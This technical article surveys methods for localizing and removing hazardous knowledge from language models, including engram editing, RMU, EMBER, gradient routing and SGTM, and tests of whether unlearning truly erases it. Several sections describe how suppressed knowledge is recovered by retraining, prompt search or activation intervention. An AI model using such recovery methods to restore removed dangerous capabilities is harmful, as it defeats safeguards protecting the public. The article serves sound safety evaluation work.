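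Planted knowledge is still useful for checking a localization method. A developer who claims to have found a model's knowledge of nerve agents could plant invented chemistry in copies of the same model, some in whole neurons and some in scattered weights, and report how much of it the method finds. Success would not prove the claim about nerve agents. But if the method finds only 14% of the planted neurons, as integrated gradients did in GPT-2 XL, there is little reason to trust it on knowledge whose location is unknown.

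## The engram criteria written as equations

Unless researchers chose where to plant a piece of knowledge, they need a definition of what would count as its location. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, took their definition from neuroscience. They wrote four criteria for an engram (specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity) as equations and solved them for the weights. Their method takes a trained network, examples of the target knowledge and examples of other knowledge, and calculates which part of each weight matrix is the target's engram. Subtracting that part should remove the knowledge.

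### From four criteria to one formula

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into an output $Wx$. The columns of $X^+$ are the inputs to $W$ when the network processes target data. The columns of $X^-$ are the inputs to $W$ when it processes reference data, which covers knowledge that should stay in the network. The engram $W^+$ is a matrix of the same size as $W$.

| Criterion | Requirement | In symbols |
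|---|---|---|
| Reactivation, sufficiency | The engram alone gives the usual response to target inputs | $W^+X^+ = WX^+$ |
| Necessity | Without the engram, there is no response to target inputs | $(W-W^+)X^+ = 0$ |
| Specificity | The engram gives no response to reference inputs | $W^+X^- = 0$ |

The equations for sufficiency and necessity are the same equation rearranged. In mice, silencing cells and stimulating them are separate experiments that can disagree. Here, any $W^+$ that passes one test also passes the other. That leaves two conditions, which Kwon and colleagues combine into one problem:

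$$\min_{W^+} \|(W-W^+)X^+\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^+X^- = 0.$$

In words, the engram should reproduce as much of the target response as possible while ignoring the reference data. To solve this, they put both conditions side by side, as $W^+[X^+\;X^-] = [WX^+\;\,0]$, and apply the pseudoinverse (written †). This gives an exact solution if one exists and otherwise the one with the smallest squared error:

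$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}, \qquad \Sigma^+ = X^+X^{+\top}, \quad \Sigma^- = X^-X^{-\top}.$$

$\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ summarize which input numbers are active on each dataset, how strongly, and in which combinations. The formula combines them into a filter, $P = \Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$, which roughly divides the target's activity in each direction by the total activity. Computing $P$ takes one pass through the data and no training.

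### Two cases by hand

Take a neuron with input weights $(3, 2)$. It responds with 3 to the target input $(1,0)$ and with 5 to the reference input $(1,1)$. The filter is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

so the engram is $(3,2)P = (3,-3)$. It responds with 3 to the target and 0 to the reference. Subtracting it leaves $(0,5)$, which responds with 0 to the target and still with 5 to the reference. All the criteria hold exactly even though the two inputs overlap, because the reference also uses the second number and the filter can tell them apart by it.

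This engram describes a change to the neuron's weights, not a subset of them, and that change can be larger than the weights themselves. The engram has −3 where the neuron has 2, and its vector length is 4.2, compared with 3.6 for the neuron's weights.

Now suppose the target is $(1,0)$ and the references are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The filter becomes

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

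and the engram is $(1.5, 0)$. It takes half of the response to the target and half of the response to the identical reference input. Strictly enforcing $W^+X^-=0$ would have allowed only an engram of zero, since the references cover both directions. The formula therefore trades specificity against the other criteria. Kwon and colleagues call it a soft projection and compare it to the overlap between engrams in the brain.

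The split also depends on the amount of reference data. If the reference data contained $(1,0)$ 99 times, the filter would take 1% of the shared response instead of half. The same model can therefore have a different "engram" for nerve agents depending on how many pesticide texts the researcher puts in the reference set.

### What holds by construction

The filter depends only on the inputs, so the equations hold for any weights. In the first case, a neuron with weights $(-7, 4)$ would have the engram $(-7, 7)$, which also meets every criterion. Even an untrained neuron with random weights would have an engram that meets them all. A mouse experiment can fail to find cells that pass the tests, but this formula gives an engram whenever the target inputs differ enough from the references. Meeting the criteria inside a layer is therefore no evidence that the layer stores the target.

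The behavior of the whole edited network is a real test because the formula never uses the network's answers, and changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. Nothing guarantees that the edited network will lose the target knowledge or keep the rest.

Subtracting the engram is also equivalent to leaving the weights alone and filtering their input. If the researcher subtracts a share $\alpha$ of the engram, then

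$$(W-\alpha W^+)x = W\,(I-\alpha P)\,x.$$

$P$ scales each of its eigenvectors by a factor between 0 and 1, so for any $\alpha$ below 1, the filter $I-\alpha P$ weakens some inputs but blocks none completely. Multiplying the edited weights by the filter's inverse would restore the original weights exactly, but an attacker would first have to know or estimate $P$.

The same formula has also come from work with no connection to engrams. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, wanted to change how an image generator responds to some phrases while preserving its response to others. If the new responses are set to zero, their solution is

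$$W_{\text{new}} = W\,\Sigma^-(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{-1} = W - W^+.$$

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge the correspondence and prove, under simplifying assumptions, that subtracting the whole engram equals one step of natural gradient descent (a form of training that takes the geometry of the inputs into account) toward a smaller target response. Both results suggest that the formula is an efficient way to change a response. This is useful, but it could work even if the response weren't stored in the part removed.

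Edits in this family can leave a concept recoverable. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) used Unified Concept Editing to erase ten kinds of object from an image generator. A classifier recognized the erased object in 4.4% of images made with ordinary prompts, and in 71.2% after they searched for an input that would bring the object back. The edit changed only the weights that read the text prompt, so the result is at most a warning about edits to every layer of a language model.

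### Removing a class from an image classifier

Kwon and colleagues removed one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from a trained classifier. They compared the result with a model retrained without that class, using a trade-off score called Tug-of-War:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-d_{\text{forget}})(1-d_{\text{retain}})(1-d_{\text{test}}).$$

Each $d$ is the difference in accuracy between the edited and the retrained model on one dataset. The engram edit scored 0.984. Two retrained models that differed only in their random seeds scored 0.999 against each other, and the best rival method scored 0.956.

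The score depends on the strength $\alpha$. If $W^+$ were exactly the memory, subtracting all of it ($\alpha = 1$) should work best. On CIFAR-10, though, the best strength was 0.6, and subtracting the full engram scored only 0.930. On CIFAR-100, the search returned 1.6, which removes more than the whole engram, although a strength of 1 did marginally better in the final comparison. Kwon and colleagues chose these strengths using the trade-off score itself, which no one could do without a retrained model to compare with.

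On CIFAR-10, subtracting the engram at strength 0.6 brought the model's accuracy closest to that of a retrained model, but the forgotten class remained more clearly separated from the others in the network's internal features than it would be after retraining. The measure of separation was 0.611 at strength 0.6, compared with 0.410 for the retrained model and 0.379 after subtracting the full engram.

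The evidence for specificity is good. On CIFAR-100, removing one class, such as maples, lowered accuracy on other classes in the same broad category, such as oaks, by an average of 0.80 percentage points. Accuracy on classes from other categories barely changed.

### Forgetting invented authors

For their language-model test, Kwon and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's invented authors from a Llama 3.2 1B model trained on them. They tried an edit strength of 0.6 for every matrix and an adaptive version that edits a matrix more strongly when its engram is large relative to its weights. The table compares these with Unified Concept Editing and with two methods that train the model in many small steps, SimNPO and AltPO (which teaches alternative answers). Forgetting, usefulness and privacy are scored from 0 to 1, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. Exact memorization is scaled so that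 the model before unlearning scores 1 and a model that never saw the forgotten authors scores 0.

| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Usefulness | Privacy | Exact memorization (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | 0.955 | 0.925 | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.095 |
| SimNPO | 0.945 | 0.944 | 0.971 | 0.923 | 0.104 |
| Engram, adaptive | 0.818 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| Engram, 0.6 everywhere | 0.698 | 0.918 | 0.880 | 0.483 | 0.007 |
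| Unified Concept Editing | 0.659 | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.418 | 0.135 |

The engram edits scored best on exact memorization, and the adaptive version also had the best forgetting score. They took about two minutes, compared with tens of minutes for the iterative methods. They did much worse on privacy, which measures how hard it is to use a model's confidence on the forgotten text to tell the edited model from one never trained on the authors. *OpenUnlearning*, the evaluation suite used, links low privacy scores to both forgetting too little and forgetting too much, so the score alone doesn't show which happened here.

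Most of the engram method's advantage over Unified Concept Editing seems to come from adapting the strength to each matrix. About three quarters of the gap in the overall score disappears when the engram method, like Unified Concept Editing, uses the same strength for every matrix. Kwon and colleagues instead suggest that the advantage comes mainly from the pseudoinverse handling rarely used directions better.

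### Query, key and gate weights

To see where the model stored information about the authors, Kwon and colleagues divided the size of each matrix's engram by the size of the matrix, $\|W^+\|/\|W\|$. The ratio was highest for query and key matrices, which determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, and gate matrices, which help determine how active each MLP neuron is. They then applied the adaptive edit to only some types of matrix.

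| Matrices edited | Overall | Forgetting | Usefulness | Privacy | Exact memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.819 | 0.963 | 0.926 | 0.645 | 0.028 |
| Query, key and gate | 0.819 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.661 | 0.076 |
| Query and key | 0.510 | 0.715 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.554 |
| All except query, key and gate | 0.238 | 0.663 | 0.968 | 0.099 | 0.505 |

Editing the query, key and gate matrices worked as well overall as editing everything. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the target memory resides in these matrices, because editing only the others "completely" failed to unlearn it. "Completely" overstates the failure, since editing only the others still cut exact memorization by about half, and the low overall score comes mostly from privacy.

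The comparison also favours the chosen matrices, because the adaptive version edits a matrix weakly when its ratio is low, and the other matrices have low ratios. As in the truthfulness and unlearning experiments, a fair test would tune the strength separately for each group. There would also need to be an explanation of why editing only the query and key matrices made the model less useful than editing them together with the gates did.

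The location is also large. In this model, the query, key and gate matrices hold about 350 million weights, more than a quarter of the total. Another reading is possible because these matrices mostly control which information the model retrieves, while other matrices supply much of the content. Editing the query, key and gate matrices could stop the model from retrieving information about an author without deleting that information, much like a silent engram in a mouse.

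### Counting the starting weights as zero

Because an engram is a change, the derivation begins with $\Delta W$, the weights after learning minus the weights before it. The final formula replaces $\Delta W$ with the whole trained matrix, as if the weights had started at zero. Kwon and colleagues argue that a network's random starting weights give no coherent response worth preserving.

That is reasonable for a network trained from scratch on one task. It is harder to defend for TOFU, where the model had learned English and much else before it saw the invented authors. Suppose a neuron's response to a target input was 3.0 before this training and 3.2 afterwards. Learning about the authors added 0.2, but the formula attributes all 3.2 to their engram. Removing the engram reduces the response to zero, whereas in a model that had never seen the authors, the neuron would still respond with about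 3. This may be one reason for the low privacy scores.

In a blog post, *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, Kwon takes a stricter view of memory. He argues that if memory exists as a stored thing, it has to lie in the change that learning made, because "there is nowhere else for it to go." For TOFU, researchers can measure that change directly by subtracting the model's weights before it was trained on the fictional authors from its weights afterward. When Kwon and colleagues put this difference into the formula, the overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446 and exact memorization rose from 0.028 to 0.617.

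The change must contain what the model learned about the authors, since undoing it completely would restore a model with no knowledge of them. Kwon and colleagues attribute the poor result to interactions between layers. Returning a layer to its earlier response, instead of to zero, requires knowing how the edits to other layers will alter its input, and the one-pass formula does not account for this. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the version that works, which returns the response to zero, does not isolate a memory trace.

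They concede much of this in an appendix, where they say the method finds functionally separable parts of the trained model and doesn't reconstruct what each concept contributed during learning. They keep the word "engram" because the parts pass the four tests. They are less careful in their software's description on the package index PyPI, *Surgical unlearning of classes, concepts, and facts in any PyTorch model*, where they say the software finds the directions in the weights that "store specific information".

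### Tests still to run on a language model

The appendices contain no test of sufficiency by injection for the language model. Such a test would be easy to design with TOFU, because a model trained without the forgotten authors is available. A researcher could compute the engram for those authors in that model and in the one trained on them, replace the first engram with the second, and ask the first model about the authors. Correct answers would be far better evidence of storage than the equations.

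Matched random controls are also missing, and the layer-type comparison does not provide them. One control would subtract changes of the same size, with strengths tuned just as carefully, using filters unrelated to the forgotten authors. Another would apply the same edit to the same share of weights in randomly chosen matrices.

Kwon and colleagues also do not report relearning on the language model, although *OpenUnlearning* includes such a test. This matters because their best result is on exact memorization, a measure that *OpenUnlearning* checked using the same 1B model and the same share of authors. The measure distinguished well between models with and without the knowledge (AUC 0.90), but scored only 0.59 for robustness to relearning, where 1 means that unlearned models recover no faster than one that never saw the authors. A model can therefore appear to lack the knowledge by this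 measure and still relearn it faster than a model that never had it.

Kwon and colleagues proposed that engrams combine independently, so the order of removal makes no difference. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, tested this by using the published software to remove several facts in turn from three models with 0.5 to 1.1 billion weights. He compared subtracting engrams calculated once from the intact model with recalculating them after every removal. The final weights differed by 61% to 71% of the size of the whole edit. In one model, the order in which he removed facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre determined whether a fact about the Colosseum survived. Its average probability per token was about 43% in one order and 0.15% in the other.

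These edits may have been unusually harsh, because only a few dozen sentences defined what to forget and what to keep, which left many directions unprotected. They still show that testing one removal doesn't establish what happens after the next one.

Schessl also reports that erased knowledge partly returned. In the smallest model, removing the Eiffel Tower fact lowered the probability of the right answer from about 95% to 0.01% per token, and removing two unrelated facts afterwards raised it to 0.8%. The increase could also mean that the first edit had made the right answer less likely than if the model had never learned the fact, and that the later edits weakened this suppression. In another of the models, the first removal left the right answer less likely than if the model had picked at random from its roughly 150,000 tokens. Testing a comparable model that had never learned the fact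 would provide the baseline probability.

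## Telling removed knowledge from suppressed knowledge

A model that stops answering a question may have lost the knowledge, or an edit may have blocked access to it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a model with blocked knowledge. They trained a language model on the birth years of invented people, with the second half of its layers frozen, until it got 98% right. They then froze the first half and changed the second half to make the model unlearn some of the people. Accuracy on those people fell to 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the people it was meant to remember was 82%.

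Every weight that had changed when the model learned the birth years still had its trained value. The knowledge was present, but the ordinary cue no longer retrieved it, as with a silent engram in a mouse. Someone looking only at the scores could have concluded that the second half stored the birth years.

Measures based on a model's output are poor evidence of removal. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) labels a result "true erasure" if the model names the forgotten person in at most 5% of its answers and gives the name little probability in the first few tokens. By this rule, the targets were erased from an edited Llama model with eight billion weights but only hidden in one with three billion. But both measures concern what the model says or is about to say, so a model that still stores the knowledge but thoroughly blocks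 its expression could pass.

### What RMU changes

In a later version of the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues replaced CUT with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which became one of the most widely used unlearning methods. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless target instead of a novice's activations. Let $h(x)$ be the model's activations at one chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ those of the original model. RMU trains the weights to minimize

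$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(x) - h_0(x)\|^2 .$$

The direction $u$ is random but fixed, $c$ sets how far along it the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method protects other text. *Forget What Comes Next* explains that if all hazardous passages reach the same point, later layers can't tell them apart, so the model has to respond to them all alike.

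This formula doesn't refer to where the knowledge is stored. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the layer and the choice of weights to update as settings to tune. Training with the formula also can't change any weight above the chosen layer, because those weights have no effect on $h(x)$. If RMU acts at layer 7 of a 32-layer model, it doesn't change anything stored in layers 8 to 32.

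The choice of target direction hardly matters either. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthful answers. RMU still unlearned the WMDP material, and the models also became more truthful on TruthfulQA. These results suggest that RMU works by moving activations to where later layers can't use them.

The unlearning method RMU can move a model's activations without affecting the facts it was meant to remove. *Compared to What?* (2026), which calibrates tests of unlearning on models where the knowledge is present, absent or suppressed, describes a failed attempt to use RMU on GPT-2. The activation at the first token of a prompt is normally about 3,000 units long, compared with about 87 elsewhere, and almost all of RMU's update went into moving this one activation. The model got worse at predicting ordinary text but still answered every question about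 the forget set correctly.

Even when RMU stops a model from showing hazardous knowledge, much of that knowledge can remain. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) cites an analysis by Arditi and Chughtai, who counteracted part of the disturbance RMU causes in the activations and recovered a significant fraction of the original knowledge. They intervened only on activations, so new training can't explain the recovery.

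Li and colleagues inferred from two tests that CUT does more than mask hazardous knowledge. Linear probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. An automated search for prompts that would extract the answers found nothing in 2,500 steps, although it needed fewer than 50 on the original model. But these methods disrupt the activations that probes read. Deeb and Roger point out that probes also fail on RMU models, even though some prompts can still draw out the knowledge. The prompt search covered only two questions, one from biology and one from cybersecurity.

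### Training on some facts and testing others

Further training is a stronger test than prompting because it can undo suppression that no prompt can bypass. But if the training data includes the facts being tested, the model's correct answers may come from that data rather than from knowledge it retained.

Deeb and Roger avoid this by splitting the facts to be unlearned into two sets, $T$ and $V$. They make the model unlearn both, retrain it on $T$ and test it on $V$. If the facts are independent, $T$ contains no information about $V$, so correct answers about $V$ must come from what remained in the weights. Retraining on $T$ can still help the model retrieve the facts in $V$, because it counteracts a general tendency to withhold answers of that kind.

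The argument requires the facts in $T$ and $V$ to be independent. Suppose $T$ includes the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital and $V$ includes a question about where the Australian parliament sits. A model that had lost both facts could learn the first and guess the second. Deeb and Roger therefore removed WMDP questions that shared information or tested a skill. Another of their datasets contains questions about the years of twentieth-century events, where knowing one date seldom reveals another.

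They define removal in terms of information. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the organization been founded in 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different.

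In the main experiments they used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in $T$ and 157 in $V$ each time. The methods were RMU, Gradient Difference and training on wrong answers. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. Their main measure is

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}.$$

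For facts from ordinary training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25%, so the need to protect other knowledge does not explain why RMU failed to remove them.

The 88% somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because the rate counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% and the unlearned one recovered to 52.8%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the share of above-chance accuracy regained would be 79%, which is still most of it.

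In the model with frozen layers, retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten birth years from 35% to 83%, about the same as for the people it was meant to remember. This confirms that the test can detect a store known to be intact, even when unlearning hides only some people's birth years.

The main exception was a model trained on invented birth years in the usual way, without frozen layers. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. To check that $T$ and $V$ were independent, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had never seen the birth years and trained it on $T$. It scored at most 31.2% on $V$. If the original model was close to perfect, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model that never learned the birth years would get.

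Late training may make shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Tests such as TOFU, which teach a model invented facts late in training, may therefore make an unlearning method look better than it would on hazardous knowledge from general training.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that knowledge remained, but a low one is weaker evidence that it is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on $T$ might unlock only $T$. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that the test doesn't suit broad abilities such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

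### Recovery without any of the forgotten examples

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, went further and trained a second model from scratch without the forget set, which showed how a model behaves when it has never learned that data. They used small image classifiers to make this retraining feasible.

One forget set consisted of 500 unusual pictures of airplanes. Using unusual pictures matters because a model can usually recognize a typical airplane picture it has never seen. The model trained from scratch got about 50% of the unusual ones right. Several unlearning methods brought the original model down to about the same level, so by this measure they seemed to have succeeded. After further training on only the retained pictures, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100% with some of those methods but stayed near 50% in the model trained from scratch.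 Training on the retained pictures wasn't enough to teach a model to recognize the forgotten ones, so the knowledge must have remained in those unlearned models.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that models resisted recovery better when their weights were further from the original model's, measured by straight-line distance. They also mixed each model's weights with the original's in varying proportions and checked whether accuracy collapsed in between. It did for the model trained from scratch, but not for several methods whose models relearned easily. Distance predicted resistance to recovery more reliably than this second test.

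They then developed methods that increase the distance directly. One adds random noise to every weight and retrains on the retain set, and another rewards the model for moving away from its starting point. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant models were the least accurate on new pictures.

Adding random noise to every weight can make knowledge hard to recover, even though it requires no information about where that knowledge is stored. So if a model passes a relearning test after an edit to 200 neurons, the result doesn't show that those neurons held the knowledge unless matched random edits fail the same test. The distance between the original and edited weights can't replace the relearning test, since an ideal deletion from a small store would change very few weights.

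### Knowledge left in the token table

An edit may miss the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) note in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that most erasure methods change only MLP layers, although the table's entries for words such as "Hogwarts" already carry information about Harry Potter. Their method, EMBER, breaks these entries into shared components and subtracts the ones that belong to the target subject. It edits at most 0.14% of the vocabulary for each subject.

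They tested it on 18 subjects, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, and then retrained the models on a few paragraphs about the erased subject. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which was 84.4% before any erasure. CRISP trains a model to suppress features linked to the subject, and SNMF removes directions from the MLP weights.

| Method | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after relearning |
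|---|---|---|
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

RMU alone seemed to erase knowledge more thoroughly than SNMF with EMBER until the models were retrained. Adding EMBER to RMU hardly changed accuracy after erasure but lowered accuracy after retraining by 23 points, so testing only after erasure would have missed the difference.

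As a control, Suslik and colleagues compared EMBER with two other changes to the same table entries. Used alone, EMBER lowered accuracy to 45.8%, while adding noise lowered it only to 76.9% and replacing the entries with the average entry lowered it to 69.6%. So the effect depends on what EMBER removes, not only on which entries it changes. This control covers only accuracy after erasure, and a matched control for relearning would provide more evidence about storage.

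The relearning figures are better for comparing methods than for measuring what knowledge survived. A model trained on paragraphs about Harry Potter may learn answers to questions about Harry Potter from them, so some of the regained accuracy could be new knowledge. Suslik and colleagues also left the model's output table unedited. In Gemma 2, their other test model, the input and output tables start out identical, so an intact copy of the erased entries remains.

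### The filtered-data baseline

Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so relearning after unlearning is informative only when compared with how a model that never had the knowledge learns it. Deeb and Roger criticize tests of relearning time for lacking this comparison. For hazardous knowledge, the comparison requires training a whole language model on data filtered to exclude the subject.

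In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models, each with 6.9 billion weights. They compiled a list of terms from papers on dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a final training stage. The milder filter used a classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data.

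Filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. On ordinary tests of dangerous biology, the filtered models scored about the same as the unfiltered model after circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that makes activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. It worked slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, while filtering worked slightly better on questions where the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

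When O'Brien and colleagues further trained the filtered and circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection from circuit breaking quickly failed, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Wikipedia articles on general subjects are unlikely to teach the answers, so circuit breaking must have left much of the knowledge in place. When the training text was about the dangerous subjects themselves, the filtered models' protection lasted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as protection added after training.

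The models also differed when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtered models could use the passage, as expected if they simply lacked the knowledge. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the passage. That may be useful as a safeguard, but it shows that circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes the subject, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of what the model has stored.

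A filtered model turns relearning speed into a measurement. Let $n_{\text{edited}}$ and $n_{\text{filtered}}$ be the numbers of training steps that the edited and filtered models need to reach the same accuracy. The share of the learning that the edited model is spared is

$$s = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{edited}}}{n_{\text{filtered}}}.$$

If the filtered model needs 2,000 steps and the edited model 100, $s$ is 0.95, and the edited model evidently had a large head start. If both need 2,000, $s$ is zero and the test gives no sign of surviving knowledge. The edited model eventually reaches the target in both cases, so reaching it doesn't show whether knowledge survived. O'Brien and colleagues themselves describe 10,000 steps as not very many, since someone able to run 100 could easily run thousands more.

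### Other reasons for fast or slow relearning

Even if editing removed a hazardous detail, a model that retains general virology knowledge could relearn the detail faster than a filtered model that lost harmless biology along with the dangerous documents. The stricter filter makes this more likely because it discards every document with two listed terms, whatever the document is about. Comparing the edited model with both filtered versions would help identify the source of its head start. If it learns much faster than the strictly filtered model but no faster than the mildly filtered one, the head start probably comes from related knowledge rather than the hazardous detail itself.

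Deeb and Roger's test reduces the same problem by using questions about facts that can't be inferred from related knowledge. Running it on both an edited and a filtered model would combine the two approaches. If the edited model then did better on $V$, the difference would be hard to attribute to general biology.

Scores can also rise because a model has got better at taking the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, far above chance, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. But training on deliberately false documents about dangerous biology still often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions. Such cues may explain part of the recovery that Deeb and Roger measured on WMDP, but recovery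 was just as strong on questions whose options were all years, where answer length can't help a model choose.

Slow relearning is ambiguous too, because an edit can make a model hard to train without removing what it knows. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) explicitly aims to delay relearning, and its method repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones. The blending may well destroy knowledge, but it could also leave a model that learns everything slowly. In the measure above, $s$ would be negative if the edited model needed more steps than the filtered one. A clearly negative value suggests damage or resistance to training, because a model can't know less about a subject than one that never encountered it.

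A value near zero could hide the same problem if surviving knowledge speeds up relearning and the damage slows it by a similar amount. To check, a researcher could teach both models an invented subject of similar difficulty. If the edited model also learns that subject slowly, its slowness on the hazardous subject is not evidence of removal.

The training settings matter for the same reason. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to withstand further training, with a wider range of settings than they used for the other methods. With suitable settings, accuracy on the held-out facts rose to the level the original model reached after the same training. A narrower search could have made it look as though RepNoise had removed the knowledge.

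## Models trained to keep hazardous knowledge in separate weights

Developers can also choose which weights should store hazardous knowledge before a model learns it. LACUNA used masks to do this with facts about invented people late in training. Other researchers have trained whole models this way on real subjects such as biology, then deleted the weights reserved for that knowledge. With this approach, researchers know which weights they meant to hold the knowledge, but they still have to show that it went there and nowhere else.

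### Gradient routing

During ordinary training, a model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The training program then computes a gradient for every weight, which indicates how changing that weight would change the prediction error, and adjusts all the weights together. In 2024, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying the gradients by numbers that depend on the text. In the simplest case, the multiplier $m_i(d)$ is 1 if text of type $d$ may change weight $w_i$, and 0 if it may not:

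$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\, m_i(d)\, g_i .$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose training on a virology paper would normally change a reserved weight by 0.02 and an unreserved weight by 0.03. With the mask, training makes only the first change. The model still uses all its weights to make predictions, so the reserved ones can build on general knowledge stored in the others.

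Cloud and colleagues tried this on a model with 700 million weights. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", and reserved 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers for what the model learned from them. After training, they deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on ordinary web text to repair the damage. They then retrained it on two documents from WMDP's biology forget set to see whether the knowledge would return. The table shows the prediction error.

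| Text | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.60 | 4.28 | 2.78 |
| General web text | 2.93 | 4.86 | 2.96 |

Deletion alone raised the error on general text even more than on hazardous biology, so its effect was not specific. After the repair, the error remained 0.18 above its starting value on hazardous biology but only 0.03 above on general text. This gap was nearly as large when the researchers left the 20 chosen tokens out of the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

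Relearning from only two documents is a weak test, and this experiment had no filtered model for comparison. A smaller experiment with children's stories included a filtered model, which resisted retraining best when the researchers had labelled every story on the target subject. Gradient routing did no better than RMU once the researchers corrected for the general damage it caused.

### Selective Gradient Masking

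The masks in that experiment block the error signal as it travels back through the activations. This disturbs learning in other parts of the network, and target text can still change some weights outside the reserved region. Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead computes every gradient as usual and then sets the unwanted ones to zero. It treats three types of text differently:

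| Type of text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (learning) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Normal | Gradients of all unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | Normal | Normal | All weights |
| Labelled as other subjects | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved weights only |

The training in the last row prepares the model for deletion by making it learn to handle other subjects without the reserved weights. To delete the target subject after training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

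Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each of the model's 16 blocks, for a total of about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model. They labelled a random tenth of the other articles as non-biology and left the rest unlabelled.

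For comparison, the researchers trained two models on filtered data and applied RMU, an unlearning method, to an ordinary model. The mild filter removed only biology, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model had before unlearning.

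| Model | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Mild filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The RMU model needed about 86% less learning than the strictly filtered model. The SGTM model needed no less than the filtered model, so this test showed no sign that the knowledge had survived in it.

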